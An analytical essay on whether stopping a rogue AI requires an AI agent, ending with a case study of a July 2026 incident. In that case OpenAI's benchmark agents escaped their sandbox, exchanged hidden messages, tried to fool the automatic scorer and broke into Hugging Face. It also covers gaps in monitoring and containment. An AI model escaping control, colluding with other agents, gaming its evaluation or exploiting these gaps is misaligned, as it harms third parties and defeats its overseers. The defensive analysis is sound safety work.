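# How much agency a defender needs to detect, attribute, pursue and take down a rogue AI

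## What it means to interdict a rogue AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users. To interdict one is to find it and stop it while it is active. Most research on rogue AI is about how to prevent it, and far less is about what to do once a rogue system is running. Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to fill this gap in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

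Stopping a rogue AI might require another AI that acts with little supervision, and people could lose control of that one too. Whether the defender needs such an AI depends on what has to be stopped and what stopping it involves.

### Which systems count as rogue

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American policy institute RAND, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate "in ways not intended by developers or users and outside human control". A rogue AI is the system responsible for such an event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the research on AI risk, defines loss of control more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

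If a coding agent strays into another company's servers and an engineer switches it off the same afternoon, it is a rogue AI by Vermeer's definition, but the episode falls well short of loss of control in the stricter sense. The broader definition is more useful to a defender because nobody knows on the first day how hard recovery will be. However, Vermeer's wording is too narrow in one respect. Read literally, it excludes a system that behaves just as its user intended when releasing it, even if the user can no longer call it back. The working definition therefore omits both the difficulty of recovery and the user's intention: a rogue AI is one that acts outside the control of its developers and users, whether or not it resists being stopped.

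As defined above, "rogue" describes only what a system does and who can stop it, whatever its motives and whether or not it is malicious. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, which is a fair complaint about headlines but not about this definition. The article also counts three major incidents in which AI agents got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run software they do not trust.

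Some rogue AIs leave their bounds during a task without anyone intending it, by taking a route to their goal that their operators had not foreseen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen: people may specify the goal badly, or the system may learn a goal that fits the intended one during testing but departs from it in use. In either case, an operator wants the system stopped and can probably help.

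Other systems go rogue because somebody set them loose. Bengio and colleagues say the motives could include profit, malice, a failure to grasp the risk and, for a few people, the wish to see superintelligent machines replace humanity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts deliberate release as a route to loss of control. In these cases, the person who knows most about the system will not help the defender. If that person still controls the system, it counts here as a weapon in an ordinary attack, not a rogue AI. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) uses the term more broadly and includes such weapons. A rogue AI and a weapon under human control can look identical to the victim at first.

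Whatever its origin, a system may also resist being stopped. Gruetzemacher calls such incidents adversarial, because the AI adapts to counter the response. It might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or deceive the people trying to delete it. Accidental incidents, by contrast, arise from the way systems connect, as when many AI agents interact faster than their overseers can follow. Breaking the connection ends an accidental incident, so an automatic cut-off may be enough, while an adversarial one requires measures that people plan and escalate.

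Loss of control also varies in severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" does less harm than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, so interdiction cannot help. Gruetzemacher likewise concludes that there is no response to plan where regaining control is impossible, and that the only useful work is to make such cases rarer beforehand.

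### Four stages and a loop

Prevention keeps a rogue AI from arising or from getting what it would need to run. For example, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends guarding model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists tracking AI chips among its measures. Protection lets likely victims withstand an attack, and recovery repairs the damage. A defender can do both without learning where the attacker is running, but interdiction has to reach the rogue AI itself.

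In a hypothetical case, a haulage company tells an AI agent to cut its cloud computing bill. The agent finds the password to a supplier's account in an old configuration file and moves itself to that account, where running costs the company nothing. The company's off switch now works only on the machine the agent left. The agent is under nobody's control, although no one planned this.

*Detection* means establishing that a rogue AI is active and locating its traces. The supplier's bookkeeper notices a charge for four machines that no one ordered. This is weak evidence, because thieves who mine cryptocurrency on other people's accounts cause similar charges. The supplier has detected a rogue AI only when an engineer reads the logs and finds a program that, without anyone's instructions, sends requests to a language model and runs the commands it returns.

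*Attribution* means finding out which machines and which model are involved, who operates them and who is responsible. The requests carry an access key, and the model's provider knows whose key it is. The haulage company then confirms by telephone that the agent belongs to it and that no one there is directing it.

*Pursuit* means keeping track of a target that moves, hides or copies itself, until someone can stop it. The supplier's machines switch off by default after a day, so the agent copies its job to new machines in another region while the three firms are still conferring. Although the agent isn't fleeing from anyone, the engineer's list of machines is now out of date, and somebody has to keep it current.

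*Takedown* means ending the target's ability to run by cutting off, seizing, deleting or powering down what it runs on. The supplier suspends the machines in both regions, and the model's provider cancels the key in the same hour.

In a variation of this case, the supplier's nightly backup had saved a copy of one machine, including the agent's job and a second working key. On Monday a technician restores that copy, and the agent starts running again. The defenders have to detect it again, and they can no longer rely on their list of machines to find it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes more generally between containment, which halts an incident, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. If defenders lift the containment before they have neutralised the system, they return to the conditions they started from. Against an adversary, the second round could well be harder, since the system may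 have learned how the defenders work.

There can also be long gaps between the stages. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND crisis exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack until about a week later in game time, and then had to advise the President again.

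Computer security teams already work in a similar order. The 2012 edition of NIST's guide to incident response goes from preparation to detection and analysis, then to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review. It has no phase for pursuit. NIST wrote it mainly for organisations that defend their own machines, where an intruder may move around but is still on systems the defender owns. A rogue AI can move to machines that belong to someone else, possibly in another country.

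The US military's sequence for striking a target fits that situation better: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Find" corresponds to detection and "track" to pursuit. "Fix" means establishing the target's position and identity, which covers the technical half of attribution but not who is responsible for the target. Takedown covers the remaining three steps. At "target" a commander chooses the means and seeks approval, and at "assess" someone checks whether the strike worked or the sequence has to start again. Both steps matter for a rogue AI, because "target" is the natural place for a human decision and the supplier in the example skipped "assess".

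### Bounded tools and AI agents

People have long done this kind of work with software they direct, and AI can contribute as either a bounded tool or an agent. A bounded tool does a specified task when asked, returns the result and stops. The supplier's engineer might give it a week of logs and ask for a list of the machines that had been sending requests to a language model. An agent chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. The engineer would tell it to find and stop every copy of the rogue AI, and the agent would decide which logs to open, which accounts to enter and what to delete, perhaps working through the night. The agent would need persistence, open-ended planning and autonomous action, but a bounded tool can be very useful without them.

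Intelligence is distinct from agency. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, how far it pursues goals, and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may think well but cannot act on the world. By the same reasoning, a highly intelligent system can remain a tool if it only answers questions.

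Bengio and colleagues concede, however, that someone could turn a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the observations that follow from each action. A defender who carries out every answer without reading it has built such an agent. Human direction therefore requires people to set the goal, choose among the options and approve the consequential steps, with enough time and information to refuse.

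Not every automatic response involves an agent. A rule that suspends a cloud account when its spending rises tenfold may act with nobody watching, but people approved the response and set its trigger in advance. Such a pre-authorised action requires no planning by the system. Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers for accidental incidents are also pre-authorised, and are modelled on stock-market trading halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors.

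The main reason to confine defenders to tools is that a defending agent could itself escape control. In 2023 Bengio argued that it seems logical to fight an enemy smarter than humans with help that is also smarter than humans, but added that these helpers might turn rogue, either because an operator misappropriates them or because the operators lose control. Two years later Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action might do and lets the action go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

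The two proposals are compatible, since a defender who needs more intelligence does not necessarily need more agency. But a guardrail can block only the actions that pass through it, and a rogue AI's actions by definition no longer do, so someone still has to find it.

Vermeer considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread through the systems a rogue AI had reached and remove it from them. It would have to break into new systems and stay in them, defeat an adaptive opponent, and remain under human control or share human aims. Vermeer doubts that the last two requirements are compatible. The hunter may lose if it has less independence than the rogue AI, and guardrails strong enough to control it may also make it too weak. It could have an advantage in computing power, though, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to scrounge.

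Vermeer nonetheless classes the hunter/killer as "tool AI", meaning narrow models with their agency removed or restricted, but a program that spreads from system to system and adapts to an opponent is an AI agent by any ordinary definition, including the one above. The paper also covers only extreme cases, in which a rogue AI is spreading worldwide and the United States must act alone and fast. Vermeer sets aside local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. The argument about hunters therefore leaves open how much agency a defender needs in a case like the haulage company's.

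Developers of security software already limit the autonomy of defensive systems because they worry about control, though most of these systems still have some. Among the systems that *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers, every offensive one can carry out some actions autonomously, compared with 85.7 per cent of the defensive ones. Developers generally and deliberately restrict the defensive systems that can act to lower-risk jobs, such as sorting alerts or running predefined repairs.

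### The claim

The idea to test is that a defender cannot interdict a rogue AI without using an AI agent, whereas people who direct bounded tools can manage prevention, protection and recovery. The idea has to specify an AI agent because it would be trivial if any agent counted. A police force or a security team is already an agent, since it has goals, makes plans and acts on them.

That statement makes two claims, and one can be false while the other is true. The first, that interdiction needs an AI agent, holds unless people with bounded tools and pre-authorised actions can complete all four stages. The second is that no other form of defence needs one, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

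This claim is a hypothesis assembled from several people's positions, and no one seems to hold it in exactly this form. Vermeer comes closest to the first half, suggesting that a system that hunts a rogue AI may need to be as independent as its target. Bengio and colleagues support part of the second half, since their guardrail would do preventive work without agency. Other researchers want to use agents for much more than interdiction. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that preset safeguards fall short against attackers who adapt. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) proposes agents that handle routine detection and response themselves and pass ambiguous or high-impact cases to human operators. Both papers count against the "only" in the claim, but less than they might appear to, because they give good reasons to use agents without proving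 that nothing else would work.

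## Persistence, open-ended planning and autonomous action

Whether interdiction needs an AI agent depends partly on what counts as an agent, and researchers disagree about that. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), the term still has no standard definition, and people use it for systems that call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and systems that adapt over time. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, does not adopt any one definition. For a defender, it is more useful to ask separately about persistence, open-ended planning and autonomous action.

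### Three capacities that come apart

*Persistence* means keeping a goal, and what one has learned while pursuing it, over a long time and through interruptions. A log archive that a company sets up to record every login for two years has a simple form of persistence. It keeps its records and its standing instruction through restarts and power cuts without doing any planning.

*Open-ended planning* means devising steps that nobody listed beforehand and revising them as the situation changes. A chess engine does this on a small scale, working out its own line of play and a new one after each reply, but it only outputs a move, which a person may play or ignore. It hardly needs persistence, since it can find a good move in a game it has not followed if someone enters the position and a few details such as castling rights. Its planning is also less open than a defender's, because the rules of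 chess fix every legal move, while no rulebook lists everything a defender might do about a rogue AI, such as phoning a foreign hosting company or writing a new search program.

*Autonomous action* means changing something in the world without a person approving that particular change. Antivirus software does this when it quarantines a suspicious file. The vendor wrote the rule and the owner switched it on, but nobody approves the removal of that file, and the software does no planning. Lassiter and Bent call such systems reactive, meaning that they respond to a stimulus by following condition-action rules and can act only in situations their designers considered in advance. This makes them predictable, but they may not respond when an opponent does something the designers never thought of.

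Pre-authorised actions like this quarantine are the most restricted kind of autonomous action. In looser kinds, people set limits and let the system choose what to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scale that runs from observing, through proposing actions and acting after approval, to acting independently "within a bounded authority envelope" and finally delegating to other systems. The antivirus program would be on the same "envelope" level as a system that may take any measure costing less than £1,000. For a defender they are very different, because only the system with the budget has to work out what to do.

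### How published accounts divide agency

Several published accounts also treat agency as a matter of degree and split it into dimensions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination. They are the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it (*underspecification*), affects the world with no human in between (*directness of impact*), behaves as if designed to pursue a measurable objective (*goal-directedness*), and makes decisions that depend on one another or looks far ahead (*long-term planning*). In the paper's example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and compiles the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

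Underspecification is close to open-ended planning, and directness of impact is close to autonomous action. Chan and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator and affect only the product in front of them, so in their view these robots are autonomous but have no agency.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can't affect anything outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 scores lower than AlphaGo on autonomy and higher on the other three dimensions. A Waymo self-driving car gets 2 for generality and 4 for the other three. Although these scores are judgements rather than measurements,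 they make it hard to believe that agency is a single quantity.

Autonomous action as defined here combines two of these dimensions, since the system must have an effect without needing approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" if a system can influence the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs and act on them. They rate a system's efficacy lower in such an environment than if it had the same power directly over physical things. A bounded tool in a defending team works in a mediated environment.

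Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, concentrate on the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and they describe five levels:

- As an *operator*, the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
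- As an *approver*, the user only clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions.
- As an *observer*, the user can watch, and can press an emergency off switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces the idea of such a scale back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, but they draw the line differently from Chan and colleagues. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the tools a system has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before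 every action, so a defender can gain capability without accepting more autonomy. Their scale does not fully carry over to this subject, because the "user" may be another AI system, and an agent at the lowest level of autonomy might therefore still have no human directing it.

Bengio and colleagues name intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances as the three ingredients of agency. They argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of the goal it has adopted in order to pursue it. Their proposed Scientist AI has no such state. It carries no memory from one query to the next and gives the same result if someone submits the same query twice. It also has no awareness of its own situation. It could still help with planning, but Bengio and colleagues warn that asking it for action plans could bring back some of the risks of agency.

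The nearest matches between these accounts and the three capacities are:

| Account | Persistence | Open-ended planning | Autonomous action | No close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Part of long-term planning | Underspecification, long-term planning | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Part of goal complexity | Goal complexity | Autonomy with efficacy | Generality |
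| Feng and colleagues | None | Who plans at each level | Autonomy | Agency as access to tools |
| Bengio and colleagues | The state that goals require | Part of intelligence | Part of affordances | Preference for an outcome |
| Lassiter and Bent | Temporal coherence | Goal-directed behaviour | Autonomy with environmental interaction | Learning and adaptation |

Goal-directedness is not one of the three capacities because it does not distinguish tools from agents. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.

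Most of these accounts treat persistence as part of another property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, list memory among the factors that raise goal complexity. Only Lassiter and Bent treat persistence separately, as "temporal coherence", meaning consistency across memory, context and intent. The separation is useful to a defender because people can probably supply persistence from outside the AI more easily than open-ended planning or autonomous action.

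### What a team can supply

An organisation can have a capacity, such as persistence, that none of its AI systems has. A murder inquiry can run for three years while detectives retire, transfer and go on holiday, because the case file holds what they have found and the rota ensures that somebody is always responsible for it. A security team can likewise pursue one goal for weeks with a tool that forgets everything after each request. The engineer on the night shift writes the tool's findings in a case file, and in the morning a colleague pastes the relevant pages into the next request.

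Developers of AI agents use much the same method. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and each new session starts blank. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* cites the AI company Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that splits an agent, apart from the model, into a log of everything that has happened, a "harness" that calls the model in a loop and passes on its requests, and a closed environment where the model can run code. Because the log is stored outside the harness, if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event.

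Persistence is therefore a property of the whole agent rather than the model, just as it is a property of the security team rather than the tool. The difference is that in the agent the model reads the record and decides what to do next, while in the team a person does.

Written records can leave out details that matter later. Anthropic notes that long tasks usually require irreversible choices about what to keep in the context window, and that it is difficult to know what later steps will need. Handover notes have the same problem. If the night engineer leaves out an odd login because it looked harmless, nobody on the day shift will know to look for it. Keeping the full log avoids this loss, but then somebody has to find the right entry among millions. A bounded tool is well suited to that search.

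People can supply open-ended planning too. The person in charge of the response might ask a tool for ten possible next steps, reject eight and add one that the tool missed. People cannot supply autonomous action, because a change that a person approves is by definition not autonomous. But they can often make it unnecessary by acting themselves, and fixed rules can cover some of the cases where people would be too slow.

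### The replacement test

The test for what each stage of interdiction requires is to replace the AI agent with people directing bounded tools and ask whether the work still gets done well enough and soon enough. Both standards depend on the stage. For example, a list of the rogue AI's machines is good enough if defenders who act on it leave no working copy behind, and soon enough if they can act before it goes out of date. Each capacity then gets one of three grades: *not needed*, *needed but suppliable by people or fixed rules*, or *needed in the AI itself*.

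A defender does not need persistence if the work fits into one sitting. For longer work, people can provide it if a case file and a rota are enough to hand the case over between shifts. The defending AI itself needs persistence only when there is too much to hand over, or when the facts change too fast for a handover.

Work that a checklist covers gets the lowest grade for open-ended planning. People can do the planning if they can devise the next step themselves or judge one that a tool suggests. If they can do neither in time, the AI has to plan.

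A defending AI needs to act autonomously only when a change cannot wait for somebody's approval and people cannot specify it in advance. If people can specify an urgent change in advance, a fixed rule is enough.

In the haulage company's case, the stray agent moved to new machines about once a day. A tool could compare the machines running on the supplier's account with those the staff had ordered, and an engineer could repeat the comparison every morning using the previous day's list. Tracking that agent takes persistence, but the engineer can supply it. The grade might change if the agent moved every few seconds, so each grade applies only to a particular kind of opponent.

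Feng and colleagues propose a related procedure, "assisted evaluation", for measuring how autonomous an agent is. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user starts to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, and helps more in each round until the agent passes. The least help with which it passes determines its autonomy level. The replacement test instead looks for the least agency an AI needs for people to succeed with it. It also adds a deadline, which matters more against a moving target than on a benchmark. Feng and colleagues only sketch their procedure and report no results, so it is a precedent for the replacement test but not evidence that such tests work.

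The test measures whether a defender needs an agent, not whether an agent would be useful. An agent might do the same work at lower cost or find things that people miss, so a defender could reasonably prefer one even where every capacity gets a low grade. The test also assumes that the defender can call on enough trained staff, which makes it easier to conclude that agents are unnecessary. A small firm with nobody on duty at the weekend may need an agent because it is short of people, even though the work itself does not require one.

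People also have to actually direct the tools. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which users who have stopped paying attention approve whatever appears, and a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy. They also argue that an agent that can earn money after a user's simple approval is about as risky as one that can earn it alone. The same reasoning applies to a defender. If an engineer has to approve two hundred commands an hour to keep up, and understands almost none of them, the AI is doing the planning and in effect deciding to act, so both capacities count as ones the AI itself needs.

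### When tools in a loop become an agent

Tools are hardest to distinguish from agents when a program repeatedly calls a question-answering model and carries out its answers. Each part looks like a tool, because the model answers one question at a time and retains nothing between questions, while the program makes no judgements. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user might accidentally build an agent this way.

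Suppose the supplier's engineer writes such a program. For each of four hundred machines, it sends the model the machine's logs, asks whether the machine has been sending requests to a language model, and enters the answer in a spreadsheet. This is a loop, but the engineer fixed every step, and no answer affects what the program does next.

The engineer adds a line that suspends any machine for which the answer is yes. The program acts without approval, but the action is still pre-authorised. This trigger is less reliable than a tenfold rise in spending because it depends on a model's judgement. A mistaken yes suspends a machine that somebody needs.

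Finally, the engineer replaces all the questions with a single one, which asks what command to run next in order to find and stop every copy of the rogue AI. The program runs the command, adds the output to a record and sends the model the whole record with the same question. The model may be the same one that filled in the spreadsheet, but now the record preserves the goal and the findings, the model devises steps that nobody listed, and the program carries them out without approval. The record, model and program each have only one of the three capacities, but together they have all three and form an AI agent.

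Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a workflow as a system in which code written beforehand determines the path through models and tools, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. Anthropic adds that agents are often simple to build, since they are typically just language models using tools in a loop and responding to the results. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) similarly defines an agent based on a large language model as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal may come from a user or another model, and the earlier steps in the loop serve as short-term memory.

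Willison's definition would also cover a version of the program that shows the engineer each command and waits for permission. The definition used here excludes that version if the engineer understands the commands and has time to refuse them. The program and the model together become an agent when the model's answers determine the next action, nobody has listed the possible actions beforehand, and no person makes a decision between the answer and the action.

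Some systems are close to the boundary between workflows and agents. Anthropic classes a system as a workflow when one model splits a task into subtasks and gives them to other models, even if nobody defined the subtasks in advance. If the subtasks are all questions about logs, the label matters little, because nothing changes until somebody acts on the results. But if they include deleting files without approval, the system both plans and acts, and a defender should treat it as an agent.

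No one fully directs the engineer's final program. The engineer set the goal, decided which commands the program may run and perhaps limited the number of rounds, which Anthropic mentions as a common way to keep control. The model chooses the steps within those limits. The engineer could take back the important decisions by making the program stop before any command that suspends or deletes something, while letting searches run unattended. However, Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential. Even a search could be consequential if logging in to a compromised machine alerted the rogue AI.

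People remain responsible in any case. Chan and colleagues stress that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility onto it, and Willison holds that accountability still distinguishes human staff from AI agents. If the program deletes the wrong files, the engineer and the supplier have to answer for it.

The replacement test therefore has to treat the model, the record and the program as one system. A defender who leaves that system running in a loop unattended has used an AI agent, even if every component was sold as a tool.

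## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, stage by stage

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. Nobody at OpenAI intended or directed the intrusion, so the agents were a rogue AI in the sense used here.

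### What the defenders were up against

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own runs, so some may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks left one another notes in Artifactory, and some exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. There they found publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and by the afternoon of 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

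OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions.

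Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of these actions failed, which made it harder for the defenders to pick out the few that succeeded.

The independent review covers little of the defence. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. Almost all public information about the defenders therefore comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which are not neutral about their own performance.

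### Detection

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents getting unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's entry points to see which respond. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other systems. They had in effect detected a rogue AI, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

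The agents carried on for another week. They gained lasting control of Artifactory and generated so much traffic that it went down late on 4 July. After a second alert on 5 July, staff found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC agents were on the internet again. The staff had closed the routes they knew about but let similar agents work on the same benchmark. Gruetzemacher warns against this mistake of lifting containment before neutralising the system.

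Eleven days passed between the June alert and the agents' return to the internet, so speed was not the problem at this point. The staff who handled the alert knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response in early July did not know about it or how much the agents' communication mattered. The response lacked persistence, which a shared case file could probably have provided.

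Hugging Face had much less warning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in security data. The company discovered the intrusion by connecting several of those signals. This mattered because each of the agents' early probes was too minor to escalate on its own, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training institute.

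The system only partly worked. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the software connected the signals but did not rate them as critical or page the on-call staff, which delayed the defenders. Another summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, also reports that the alerts had too low a priority, but says that nothing connected the signals while the attack was running. The missing page mattered more because the attack was busiest on a Saturday and Sunday.

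ZenML calls the software a security agent, but by the definition used here it was a bounded tool, because it recognised patterns and reported them. A fixed rule is enough to page a person. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a severe signal pages somebody within minutes on any day, but this helps only if the tool rates the signal's severity correctly.

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Its next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and concerned unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took full control of a machine running Artifactory. One agent solved its test task three minutes before the shutdown began.

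OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about their plans. But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and a better alarm would not by itself have changed the decision in June to let the run continue after an alert had reached people.

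### Attribution

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not who operated the system or which model it used. The company could not say whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download.

Hugging Face's responders ran "analysis agents", driven by a language model, over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

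The responders first tried commercial models, whose safety filters blocked much of the material because it contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The model helped the team decode data the attacker had disguised. According to noze, the team then found about four times as many stolen secrets as it had with a simple search of the logs. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

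The "analysis agents" were not AI agents in the full sense, because they lacked autonomous action. They studied a record of past events and gave their findings to people, and nothing in the company's live systems changed until somebody acted on those findings. How much planning they did is less clear. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a later description of the work as an "AI-assisted pipeline", which suggests a fixed series of steps, like the haulage case's program that repeated the same question for each of four hundred machines. If so, they were bounded tools in a loop. If they instead chose for themselves which events to examine next, they did some open-ended planning.

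They also passed the replacement test. The responders needed something to read thousands of events quickly, and a bounded tool could have gone through the log piece by piece while people decided which leads to follow.

It is less clear whether anyone could check the results. The METR and Redwood reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study and spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". At Hugging Face, according to SANS, the agents' monologues and stray benchmark code cluttered the evidence. Responders who rely on an AI's summary of such a log still make the decisions, but a mistake in the summary can mislead them without their noticing.

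People at OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the operator by comparing what each company had found. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname, or network address, of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

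Each company had part of the information, and matching the two parts took little more than good records and a conversation. A more capable AI at Hugging Face might have recognised the hostname sooner, but it could not have seen OpenAI's internal logs, so OpenAI would still have had to confirm what its evaluation had been doing.

### Pursuit and takedown

The agents would have been hard to chase through Hugging Face's systems. They passed commands through public web services, using more than a hundred single-use addresses, and at one point ran copies of their software on eleven servers. Whenever they restarted in a fresh sandbox, they rebuilt their tools and reconnected.

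Hugging Face's staff found the dataset-processing program that had let the agents in, shut it down and cut internal network access. They did not have to follow every copy. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The staff also worked with an outside provider to close the server that the agents had used as a base, and recovered some of the agents' logs from it.

OpenAI's first public statement on the incident credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity (OpenAI, 2026), which could mean that AI agents carried out part of the shutdown. But Hugging Face's disclosure mentions AI use only in detection and analysis, and ZenML attributes the shutdown to the security team.

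According to SANS, Hugging Face finished by rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because responders could not tell stray benchmark code from real malware. Rebuilding can replace much of the pursuit, because a defender who wipes a machine does not need to find everything hidden on it. But it is expensive, and defenders can rebuild only machines they control.

The attack may also have been weakening by then. Hugging Face's count of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. The METR and Redwood reviewers found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why. So it is unclear how well the same measures would have worked against the attack at full strength.

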